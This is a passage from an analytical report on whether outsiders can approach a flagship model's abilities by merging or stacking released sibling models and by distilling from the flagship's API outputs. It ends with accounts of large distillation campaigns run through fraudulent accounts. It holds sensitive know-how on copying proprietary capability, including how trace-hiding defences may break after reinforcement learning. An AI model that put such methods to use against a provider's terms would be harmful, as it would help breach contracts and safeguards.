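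Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merges of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained nine specialists at each size, five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. For *k* merged specialists of a model with *N* parameters, the expected loss is

*L* = *L*\* + *B* × *N*^(−β) + *A*₀ × *N*^(−γ) ÷ (*k* + *b*)

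The first two terms are a floor that depends on model size. Only the last term shrinks as one merges more specialists, roughly as 1/*k*.

The 1/*k* comes from averaging. Each task vector consists of a part that all the specialists share and a deviation of its own. Averaging *k* vectors reduces the variance of the deviations in proportion to 1/*k*. The loss surface is roughly bowl-shaped near the base model, so the deviations raise the loss in proportion to their variance. As specialists are added, the merged model converges to the base model plus the average task vector.

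If *b* is taken as zero, going from one specialist to nine removes eight-ninths of the last term. Adding more specialists, however many, could then lower the loss by at most one-eighth of that reduction. In the measurements, merging six specialists gave over 90 percent of the improvement from merging nine. Model size had a much larger effect. With nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

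Wang, Gu and colleagues held the training of the specialists constant, and they expect better or differently trained specialists to shift this floor. That improvement would come from the specialists rather than from merging. The nine kinds of Qwen specialist learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and merging them could only combine what they had learned.

Scores on ordinary tests levelled off even sooner, after about three specialists for two Llama models, and were much noisier than the loss.

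Merging separately trained models may also work less well than training one model on all the data. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for the same compute, continued pretraining generally did better than TIES merges of models trained separately on each dataset. These experiments were preliminary and tested only one merging method, but they suggest that an outsider with a single cluster has little reason to train separate models and merge them.

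### Merging checkpoints during pretraining

Developers also average saved copies, or checkpoints, from a single training run. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance reports that this raised the HumanEval programming score from 54.3 to 61.6 for a model with 100 billion total parameters, and from 31.1 to 36.6 for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The checkpoints came from a stage of training with a constant learning rate. Developers normally finish training by lowering the rate, which itself improves a model, so ByteDance tested whether merging did more than that. It took the smaller model at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two copies on another 250 billion, one at a constant rate and one with a falling rate. Averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate run produced a model that was well ahead of the falling-rate copy early on, but later the two were about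 equal. Merging thus gave the developer much the same improvement as the normal end of training, but earlier and with almost no extra computation.

Averaging checkpoints has since become a routine finishing step for some developers. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is a weighted average of its last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and performed better than any one of them. *Extra-Merge* (2026) treats plain checkpoint averaging as the standard baseline.

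Outsiders gain little from checkpoint averaging because they usually receive only the final weights, which may already include its benefit. If they continue pretraining an enlarged sibling, they can average their own checkpoints. This is well worth trying, but they should expect roughly the result of a well-finished training run, not a larger model's abilities.

### Stacking layers without training

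Another kind of merge, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge, stacks layers from one or more models into a deeper model without changing their weights. Depth up-scaling starts the same way but then continues pretraining. The source models can have different numbers of layers, but the vectors that pass between layers must have the same width, which again rules out most pairs of siblings.

The best-known example is Goliath, a model with about 120 billion parameters that a Hugging Face user called Alpindale released in November 2023. Its model card, *Goliath 120B*, lists nine overlapping slices of layers taken alternately from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, starting with layers 0 to 16 of one and layers 8 to 24 of the other. The slices add up to 137 layers, compared with 80 in each original.

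Every join has the kind of mismatch that Upstage tried to reduce in SOLAR, and there was no further training to repair it. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) considered Goliath decent but not a breakthrough, and was more surprised that it worked at all. It works partly because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so a model's middle layers receive fairly similar inputs.

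*Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct* merges Llama 3 70B with itself. It stacks seven slices of 20 layers, each starting 10 layers after the last, giving 140 layers. Its maker, mlabonne, recommends it for creative writing but says that it "struggles in other tasks", makes typos and is "quite unhinged". The model card lists no benchmark scores. mlabonne later used the same recipe to make *BigQwen2.5-125B-Instruct* and released it without testing. *BigQwen2.5-52B-Instruct*, a smaller self-merge, has reported scores of 59.8 on BBH and 17.8 on hard competition mathematics, but these are hard to interpret without the scores of the 32-billion-parameter original.

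Llama 3 allows a check on self-merging because Meta eventually released its large model. In spring 2024, outsiders had the 70-billion-parameter model and were waiting for the larger one. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Meta published the weights of all three sizes. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, placed the 405-billion-parameter model's benchmark results in the class of GPT-4 and above. The maker of the self-merge had told users not to expect it to outperform GPT-4 outside some very specific uses. Nobody seems to have run both models on the same tests, so we can't calculate how much of the gap the self-merge closed, but these two descriptions don't suggest that it came close to the larger model.

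Meta came close to its flagship's performance with a new, better model the same size as the smaller sibling. In *LLaMa*, Matuschak records MMLU scores of 88.6 for the 405-billion-parameter flagship and 86.0 for the new 70-billion-parameter model.

### What repeated layers add

Ng has the best measurements of stacking without training. Using two gaming graphics cards, Ng tested which layers of Qwen2-72B were worth running twice. The model's 80 layers contain 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers, and Ng scored the effect of repeating each block on two quick tests, one of difficult mental arithmetic and one of judging emotions in social situations. The best result came from repeating seven layers somewhat past the middle. Ng then repeated the same layers in a fine-tuned version of the model, which took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

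Ng reports relative improvements, which make the effect look bigger than it was. The table converts them to points.

| Test | Without repeated layers | With seven repeated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 20.1 | 23.7 | +3.6 |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.0 | 39.0 | +2.9 |
| BBH | 57.3 | 58.8 | +1.4 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 17.9 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.0 | 49.2 | +0.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 | −1.7 |
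| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 | +1.1 |

The pattern is plausible because repeating layers gives the model more computation but no new facts, and the score on the test that depends most on knowledge barely changed. But 1.1 points is a small gain on this leaderboard. DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that when the leaderboard opened, Qwen2-72B averaged 43.0 and Llama 3 70B, a model of about the same size, averaged 36.7. Choosing the better starting model therefore made more than five times as much difference to the score as repeating layers.

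Copying more layers doesn't seem to help much. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a follow-up on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, Ng used a fast predictor to rank two million arrangements, then measured the most promising on larger sets of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, running a single layer twice raised the emotion score by 0.095 and the arithmetic score by 0.018. Repeating eight layers raised them by 0.101 and 0.028. These results differ from Ng's account of the older model in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (posted under the user name dnhkng), which reported that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. In both cases, though, the useful amount of copying was small compared with Goliath and the Llama 3 self-merge, which added over 70 percent more layers.

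Stacking now has other uses. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) joins a tuned model's early layers to its base model's late layers to get more varied answers.

### Branch-Train-MiX

Branch-Train-MiX combines merging with upcycling, and spends real compute on both. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started at Meta from Llama 2 7B and proceeded as follows:

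1. Make three copies and train them separately, on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia.
2. Put the feed-forward blocks of these specialists, and of the original model, side by side as four experts in each layer.
3. Average the attention parts and everything else.
4. Add a router that picks two experts per token, and train the whole model on another 80 billion tokens.

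Unlike the copies in plain upcycling, these experts already differ when the router first sees them.

Llama 2 also came in a 13-billion-parameter version, which can stand in for the flagship. The "dense" column shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on the same text without added experts.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Dense, same text | Branch-Train-MiX | Llama 2 13B | Dense share | Branch-Train-MiX share |
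|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.6 | 18.3 | 27.4 | 16.3 | 126% | 244% |
| Code | 16.8 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 117% | 223% |
| World knowledge | 37.4 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 85% | 138% |
| MMLU | 46.1 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 55% | 96% |
| Common-sense reasoning | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 0% | 7% |
| Average | 40.7 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 81% | 153% |

The merged model far outperformed the larger one in the subjects its specialists were trained on. In common-sense reasoning, which none of them were trained on, it closed almost none of the gap between the sibling and the larger model. Beating the larger model in mathematics and code is a modest achievement, because that model had no such extra training in them. The larger model is also less than twice the sibling's size, and the merged model uses about 11 billion parameters per token, nearly as many as the larger model.

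The procedure took 926 GPU-days, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues say is less than half the extra compute that went into Llama 2 13B. Plain upcycling, with slightly more compute and less than half as many tokens, averaged 47.3. Training the specialists separately therefore raised the average by only 0.6 points. Its practical advantage is that different groups could each train a specialist on their own hardware and combine them later. However, the last stage used Llama 2's original training data, which outsiders don't have.

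### Combining skills and exceeding the best part

On world knowledge, the Branch-Train-MiX model beat its Wikipedia specialist by 41.0 to 39.5, though by then it had trained on another 80 billion tokens. It fell slightly short of its specialists in mathematics and code, averaging 27.4 against about 29 on the two mathematics tests and 34 against 36 on the two programming tests. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during a short version of the last training stage, the average score stayed the same, which suggests that the experts already had the skills and the model only had to learn when to use them.

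The same distinction explains some of the field's more striking results. ByteDance's paper cites a DARE merge of WizardLM and WizardMath that scored 66.3 on school arithmetic, compared with 2.2 for WizardLM alone. WizardMath was a mathematics specialist, so most of the 64-point gain came from a skill that one of the merged models already had.

Merging models can still produce an ability that none of them had. A model good at mathematics and a model good at Japanese may both fail at a mathematics problem in Japanese that their merge can solve. This helps an outsider if the flagship's advantage lies in such combinations, but not if the flagship can find software flaws that no released model can find, because then no released model has that skill to contribute to the merge.

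*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged independently fine-tuned models and tested them on 16 standard benchmarks. Some of the merges outscored both the base model and every model that went into them, but the results depended heavily on the merging method. Merges made with TIES stayed close to the base throughout. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the TIES score went from 0.16 above the base with four models to 0.08 below it with twelve. Standard benchmarks consist largely of short questions, so even the successful merges are weak evidence of how merging performs on hard tasks.

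High scores on public leaderboards deserve more suspicion, since merging takes so little computing that one person can make a hundred versions and submit the best. If each version would get half the questions right in the long run, chance alone would give the top scorer about 54 percent on a test of 1,000 questions. The real figure would be lower, because merges of the same models tend to make the same mistakes, but many merges are reported to gain less than four points. Ng avoided this problem by using separate tests to choose the layers.

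Contamination makes it worse, because if one of the merged models trained on the test questions, its merges can inherit the answers, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring merges will tend to favor that model. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites signs of contamination as one reason the company replaced its leaderboard's tests in 2024, along with scores that had reached a ceiling. Some models moved by as many as 59 places on the new tests.

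## Experiments on training a student from a stronger model's outputs

Merging cannot supply a skill that no released model has. However, an outsider who can query the flagship can collect its answers and train a sibling on them. This is called distillation, where the flagship is the teacher and the sibling is the student. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the outsider also chooses which skills to copy by deciding what to ask.

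### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities. The loss at one position is

loss = −[*p*_T(1) ln *p*_S(1) + *p*_T(2) ln *p*_S(2) + …]

where *p*_T and *p*_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Some developers first flatten both sets with a setting called the temperature, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

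In the other form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, as it would on any other text. The loss is −ln *p*_S(*a*), where *a* is the token the teacher wrote.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a glass of" and only three tokens can follow. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's current probability for each token, which determines how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for that token up or down.

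| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push if the teacher wrote "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| wine | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

With full probabilities, the loss is 0.70 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.609 + 0.05 × 1.204, or about 0.95, and it would fall to 0.75 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A training step on the text alone makes "wine" less likely, although the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

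The error averages out over many samples, because the teacher writes "wine" a quarter of the time. Training on text therefore gives the student the same information as training on the probabilities, but with far more noise. Estimating the 5 percent for "milk" to within about one percentage point would take nearly 500 continuations of the same sentence, and a training set usually has one.

### What an API leaves out

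The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a developer can use even the internal activations of its own flagship, while outsiders often have only the outputs. Some APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which gives outsiders part of the missing information. If an API returned only the top two tokens, and they accounted for 95 percent of the probability, it would not show how the other 5 percent was spread across the rest of the vocabulary, which in real models has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

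Training on outputs loses further information when the teacher is a reasoning model. Such models write a reasoning trace, often much longer than the answer, in which they try approaches and check their work. The Forum notes that companies usually hide the full trace from users; OpenAI, for instance, shows only a summary. A student trained on the visible output gets a correct solution without most of the steps that led the teacher to it.

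### Letting the teacher grade the student

A student trained only on the teacher's text has another problem. In training, it always continues from something the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this exposure bias and describes a remedy, on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it token by token. A common score for a token *a* is

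ln *p*_T(*a*) − ln *p*_S(*a*)

In the example, a student that writes "milk" gets a score of ln(0.05 ÷ 0.30), or −1.8, and one that writes "wine" gets +0.2. Training then makes the high-scoring tokens more likely. This works like reinforcement learning, except that the student gets a score for every token instead of a single score at the end.

An outsider would need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. An API that only writes new text does not supply them.

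| Method | What the teacher must supply | Usual availability through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | A few at most |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text | Yes, but often with only a summary of the reasoning |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's own text | Rarely; written comments or grades instead |

Someone with no access to the flagship can still use a version of the method in which the sibling teaches itself. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) starts the teacher and student from the same checkpoint and gives only the teacher extra guidance about the task. The student learns to act as if it had the guidance. This can improve the sibling, but what it learns comes from the guidance and its own abilities, not from the flagship.

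### A scaling law for distillation

Earlier reports disagreed about whether distillation during pretraining produces better models than ordinary training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out to explain when it does. At Apple, they trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students started from random weights and learned from the teachers' full probabilities. The law they fitted is

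*L*_S = *L*_T + *L*_T^(−*c*₀) × [1 + (*L*_T ÷ (*d*₁ × *L*_alone))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) × (*A* × *N*_S^(−α) + *B* × *D*_S^(−β))^γ

- *L*_S and *L*_T are the losses of the student and teacher on real text.
- *L*_alone is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.
- *N*_S is the student's size and *D*_S the number of tokens it learns from.
- The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

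Everything after the first *L*_T is a penalty for imperfect imitation. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and with unlimited size and text the student would match the teacher. The teacher's size does not appear in the formula because teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. The law predicted students' losses to within about 1 percent. It has at least one flaw. The penalty is always positive, but some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

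The penalty also grows as the teacher improves, so a better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that replacing a teacher with a loss of 2.4 by one with a loss of 2.2 raises the penalty from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues observed it directly. As teachers improved, their probabilities became harder for students to reproduce, and eventually the students got worse.

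*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for the best teacher size for a given student size. Busbridge and colleagues' later law depends on how well each model can learn, which is only partly a matter of size. A small sibling trained on trillions of tokens may therefore be able to learn from a stronger teacher than its size suggests, though nobody has tested the law on such a model.

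Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute or text, which was higher for larger students. A plausible reason for this limit is that a teacher's probabilities are an imperfect copy of real language, so a student that imitates them for long enough learns the teacher's errors too. Training a teacher just to produce one student was always worse than using the same compute to train the student directly, so distillation was worthwhile only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

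The flagship already exists, so an outsider meets this last condition. The first condition is less encouraging, because released siblings have usually trained on so much text that further distillation on ordinary web pages may gain little over ordinary training. But the law covers only loss on web text, and outsiders are more likely to want what the flagship learned after pretraining, such as working through a hard problem.

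### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early imitation models were small open models fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and some of their makers reported about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. These results seemed to show that a flagship could be copied with few resources. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output.

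Paid raters compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, training on general conversations did not improve the models and sometimes made them worse. The students had copied ChatGPT's style, including its use of lists. Meta's untuned LLaMA used a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, while the most heavily trained imitation model used one in 81 percent.

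The researchers also trained students on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge found in Wikipedia. The table shows their scores on that test.

| Student | Before | After general conversations | After similar questions | ChatGPT | Share, general | Share, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
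| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |

The 6,000 examples probably didn't teach the students many of the facts in the test. The test counts only exact answers, so learning to answer in two or three words would raise a student's score, and learning to chat would lower it, even if the student's knowledge stayed the same. Both shares probably exaggerate the change in knowledge.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and that outsiders would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data. This still seems right for facts. If a fact is missing from both the sibling and the collected answers, training on those answers cannot supply it, and a flagship knows far more facts than anyone would think to ask about. The study is a weaker guide to skills, because ChatGPT's answers at the time contained no long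 reasoning and the conversations came from whatever people had happened to post online.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much more a student could learn from a teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained a 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic. The model learned to write long reasoning traces in which it checked and revised its own work. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces.

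DeepSeek trained the student in the table from Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's untuned base model, so the starting column gives scores that other researchers measured for Alibaba's tuned version.

| Test | Starting score | Distilled student | DeepSeek-R1 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
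| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

These are large shares for a student with about a twentieth of the teacher's total parameters, though the student's 32 billion active parameters are close to the teacher's 37 billion. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students. At least for the 32-billion-parameter base model, distillation worked much better on AIME than reinforcement learning alone, which scored 47.0.

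The share is lowest on graduate science, which needs specialised knowledge as well as reasoning. ServiceNow's Apriel models showed a similar pattern. The pattern is also consistent with the 2023 study, where students did best on tasks close to their training examples. A mathematical method learned from one set of problems works on many others, which is not true of most facts.

DeepSeek's task was easier than an outsider's would be because it had R1's complete traces and could generate as many as it liked. The tests were also short, self-contained problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that it had not applied reinforcement learning on a large scale to software engineering, so a student could learn less from R1's outputs about the long tasks that matter most in a flagship today.

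### Long tasks

Copying an agent is harder because every action changes what the student sees next. Once the student acts differently than the teacher would have, it may face a situation that appears in none of the teacher's recorded runs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of training on recordings. It also notes that failed runs can be useful because they may show how to diagnose and recover from errors.

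The strongest teacher is not always the best choice here either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which small students learned more from short reasoning by smaller teachers than from the long traces of strong ones. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) separates a teacher's ability from the usefulness of its recordings. It trains Qwen3 students with 8 and 32 billion parameters on recordings from four teachers, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, using only tasks that all four solved. Without that restriction, a stronger teacher would also contribute harder tasks, and it would be unclear whether the teacher or the tasks had helped the student.

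On-policy distillation provides the teacher's guidance in the situations the student actually reaches, but it has its own difficulties on long tasks. According to *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), a student's early deviations accumulate until the teacher's later guidance is of little use. In its experiments, replacing a student's action with the teacher's at a point where the two models strongly disagreed improved the outcome in about 31 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent at randomly chosen points. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) also criticizes matching the teacher equally at every token, because a large difference in wording may not affect the task, while the guidance that would help may be beyond the student's current ability.

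*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B to teach smaller models from the same family, including one with 1.7 billion parameters, on text-based household tasks and science experiments. Its method lets the teacher step in more where the two models disagree. For that student, the method beat the best competing one by 10.1 points on the science experiments and by 7.4 on one type of household task. These margins compare distillation methods, so they do not measure how much of the gap to the teacher the student closed. Qwen3-32B is also an open model, and the researchers had all its probabilities.

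For an outsider with only API access, the most relevant result is in *CoT-Proxy* (2026). Its students were already reasoning models, good at single problems but weak at long tasks. The researchers trained them on the teacher's actions without any of its reasoning, and added a term to the loss that kept them close to their original behaviour. The students still learned to carry out long tasks, possibly because such models fail at them more from executing steps unreliably than from reasoning badly.

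Many current siblings are reasoning models of this kind. A developer that sells an agent can hide the agent's reasoning but not all of its actions, because the customer's software often has to carry them out.

### Exact reasoning traces or summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, directly tests how much a teacher's hidden reasoning adds to a student's training. A teacher of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student, one on the full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that users can see. Both students later got a small amount of reinforcement learning.

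The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the scores on two cybersecurity tests. The first two rows are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Condition | ExploitBench, summaries | ExploitBench, full traces | SEC-bench Pro, summaries | SEC-bench Pro, full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
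| After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 | – | – |

OpenAI concludes that keeping traces secret limits how much capability others can copy. At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces clearly did better, but the student trained on summaries still reached 73 percent of its score on ExploitBench and 80 percent on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8, so it does not reliably make up for the missing reasoning.

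With the small budget, the two students' ranking reversed on ExploitBench. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of budget, while the other had learned to be brief. The comparison used only one starting model, so it needs to be repeated with other students and training methods, which OpenAI plans to do. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The scores cover only the two trained students, not the teacher or the starting model, so one can't calculate how much of the gap between the starting model and the teacher either student closed.

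Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that researchers usually test a student immediately after distillation, although anyone serious about copying a model would train the student further. In their experiments, after reinforcement learning, students that had learned from information easily available through current APIs improved as much in reasoning as students that had learned from full hidden traces.

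The two results may be compatible. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. The experiments also involved different skills. A student can easily practise mathematics on problems with known answers and so rediscover steps that a summary leaves out, but realistic practice in finding and exploiting software flaws is harder to set up. If this explains the difference, hiding traces protects a flagship most in areas where practice is hard to set up. This is a guess, and testing it would require running both experiments with the same students.

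### When the student is a sibling

Most of these experiments paired a student with a teacher from another family. A sibling usually has the same tokenizer as its flagship, so the two models divide text in the same places and their probabilities can be compared token for token. If the tokenizers differ, the probabilities have to be converted first, which loses information. A shared tokenizer helps only if the outsider can get the flagship's probabilities, and makes almost no difference if the student trains only on the flagship's text.

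Shared training data may help more. Two models trained on similar text should already agree on most tokens, so distillation would have less to correct and the teacher's answers would be easier to learn from. This effect is reasonable to expect but has not been measured. A comparison like the one with four teachers could measure it if one teacher came from the student's own family and the other teachers were equally capable.

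The main drawback is that many siblings have already been distilled from their flagships. The Frontier Model Forum lists making smaller versions of flagships among the standard authorised uses of distillation. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models and released their weights. Maverick, which was distilled from Behemoth, is another example. An outsider who trains such a sibling on text from its flagship is repeating, with less information, what the developer has already done.

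How much a sibling can still learn from the flagship's answers depends on when the developer distilled the flagship into it. A sibling that learned from the flagship during pretraining, as Maverick did, may have missed what the flagship learned later through reinforcement learning. A sibling also misses any improvements the developer makes to the flagship after the sibling's release. In both cases, the flagship's new answers contain skills that the sibling has never seen. If the developer distilled the finished flagship with full traces on the tasks the outsider cares about, the outsider should expect little further gain. Developers rarely publish enough detail to tell these cases apart, but a trial run on a few thousand answers would give some indication.

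A sibling that has already learned most of what it can from its flagship might gain more from a different teacher. Apriel-1.5 learned mainly from an open model outside its own family, and the students DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs also came from other model families.

### Whether to enlarge the student first

Busbridge and colleagues' law gives a reason to enlarge the sibling before training it on the flagship's answers. The penalty for imperfect imitation has one part that shrinks with more text and another that shrinks only with a larger student. After enough training the first part is almost gone, so more answers no longer help. A larger student can also benefit from a stronger teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students kept an advantage from distillation up to a higher compute budget.

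Larger students performed better. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's Qwen-based students scored 28.9 with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion, 69.7 with 14 billion and 72.6 with 32 billion. Going from 14 to 32 billion added only about three points, so the students were nearing a limit set by the teacher or the training examples. In the 2023 study, students trained on similar questions recovered 36 percent of the gap with 7 billion parameters and 64 percent with 13 billion.

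However, the larger students in these comparisons were fully pretrained at their final size, whereas an enlarged sibling still has to learn to use its copied layers or experts. ServiceNow enlarged models and then trained them on other models' answers, but did not train the original model on the same answers. Nobody appears to have published a direct test that trains an original sibling and an enlarged one on the same flagship's answers. Such a test would also need two runs that train the same models on equal amounts of ordinary text, to separate the effect of the answers from that of the extra training.

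The flagship's answers alone are also unlikely to provide enough text to train the added parameters. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would total 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. ServiceNow used 100 billion tokens in the first stage of training after enlarging Mistral-Nemo by only a quarter. An outsider combining the two methods would therefore have to pay for a long run of continued pretraining on ordinary text before training on the flagship's answers.

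## What distillation from commercial APIs has shown in practice

In the distillation experiments, researchers could test the student before and after it learned from the teacher. Companies have tried distillation on a far larger scale by collecting answers from rivals' commercial APIs, but outsiders know much less about the results. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies that sell access to the teacher, which can count the requests they receive but can't see how the answers are used.

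The students in these cases also belong to different model families from their teachers. No provider has described anyone training a flagship's released siblings on the flagship's answers at this scale, so these cases are evidence about distillation through an API in general, but only weak evidence about distillation into siblings.

### The campaigns that Anthropic described

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude in over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence", based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the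 American providers regarded this use as a breach of their terms of service, and therefore a contractual violation.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September with more companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
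| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | Long tasks, software engineering |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions |

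According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as well as collecting Claude's own answers to imitate. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship, which has little to do with capability. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

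The counts depend on what Anthropic detects. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American policy group SCSP, gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day for the September figure, which covers a partly overlapping period. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

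Exchange counts also combine different uses. Most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training. SenseTime, a seventh company in the September report, bought recorded conversations from data vendors, which a count of its own requests would miss.

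### OpenAI's account and the replies

Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in early 2026. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US Congress, as reported in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

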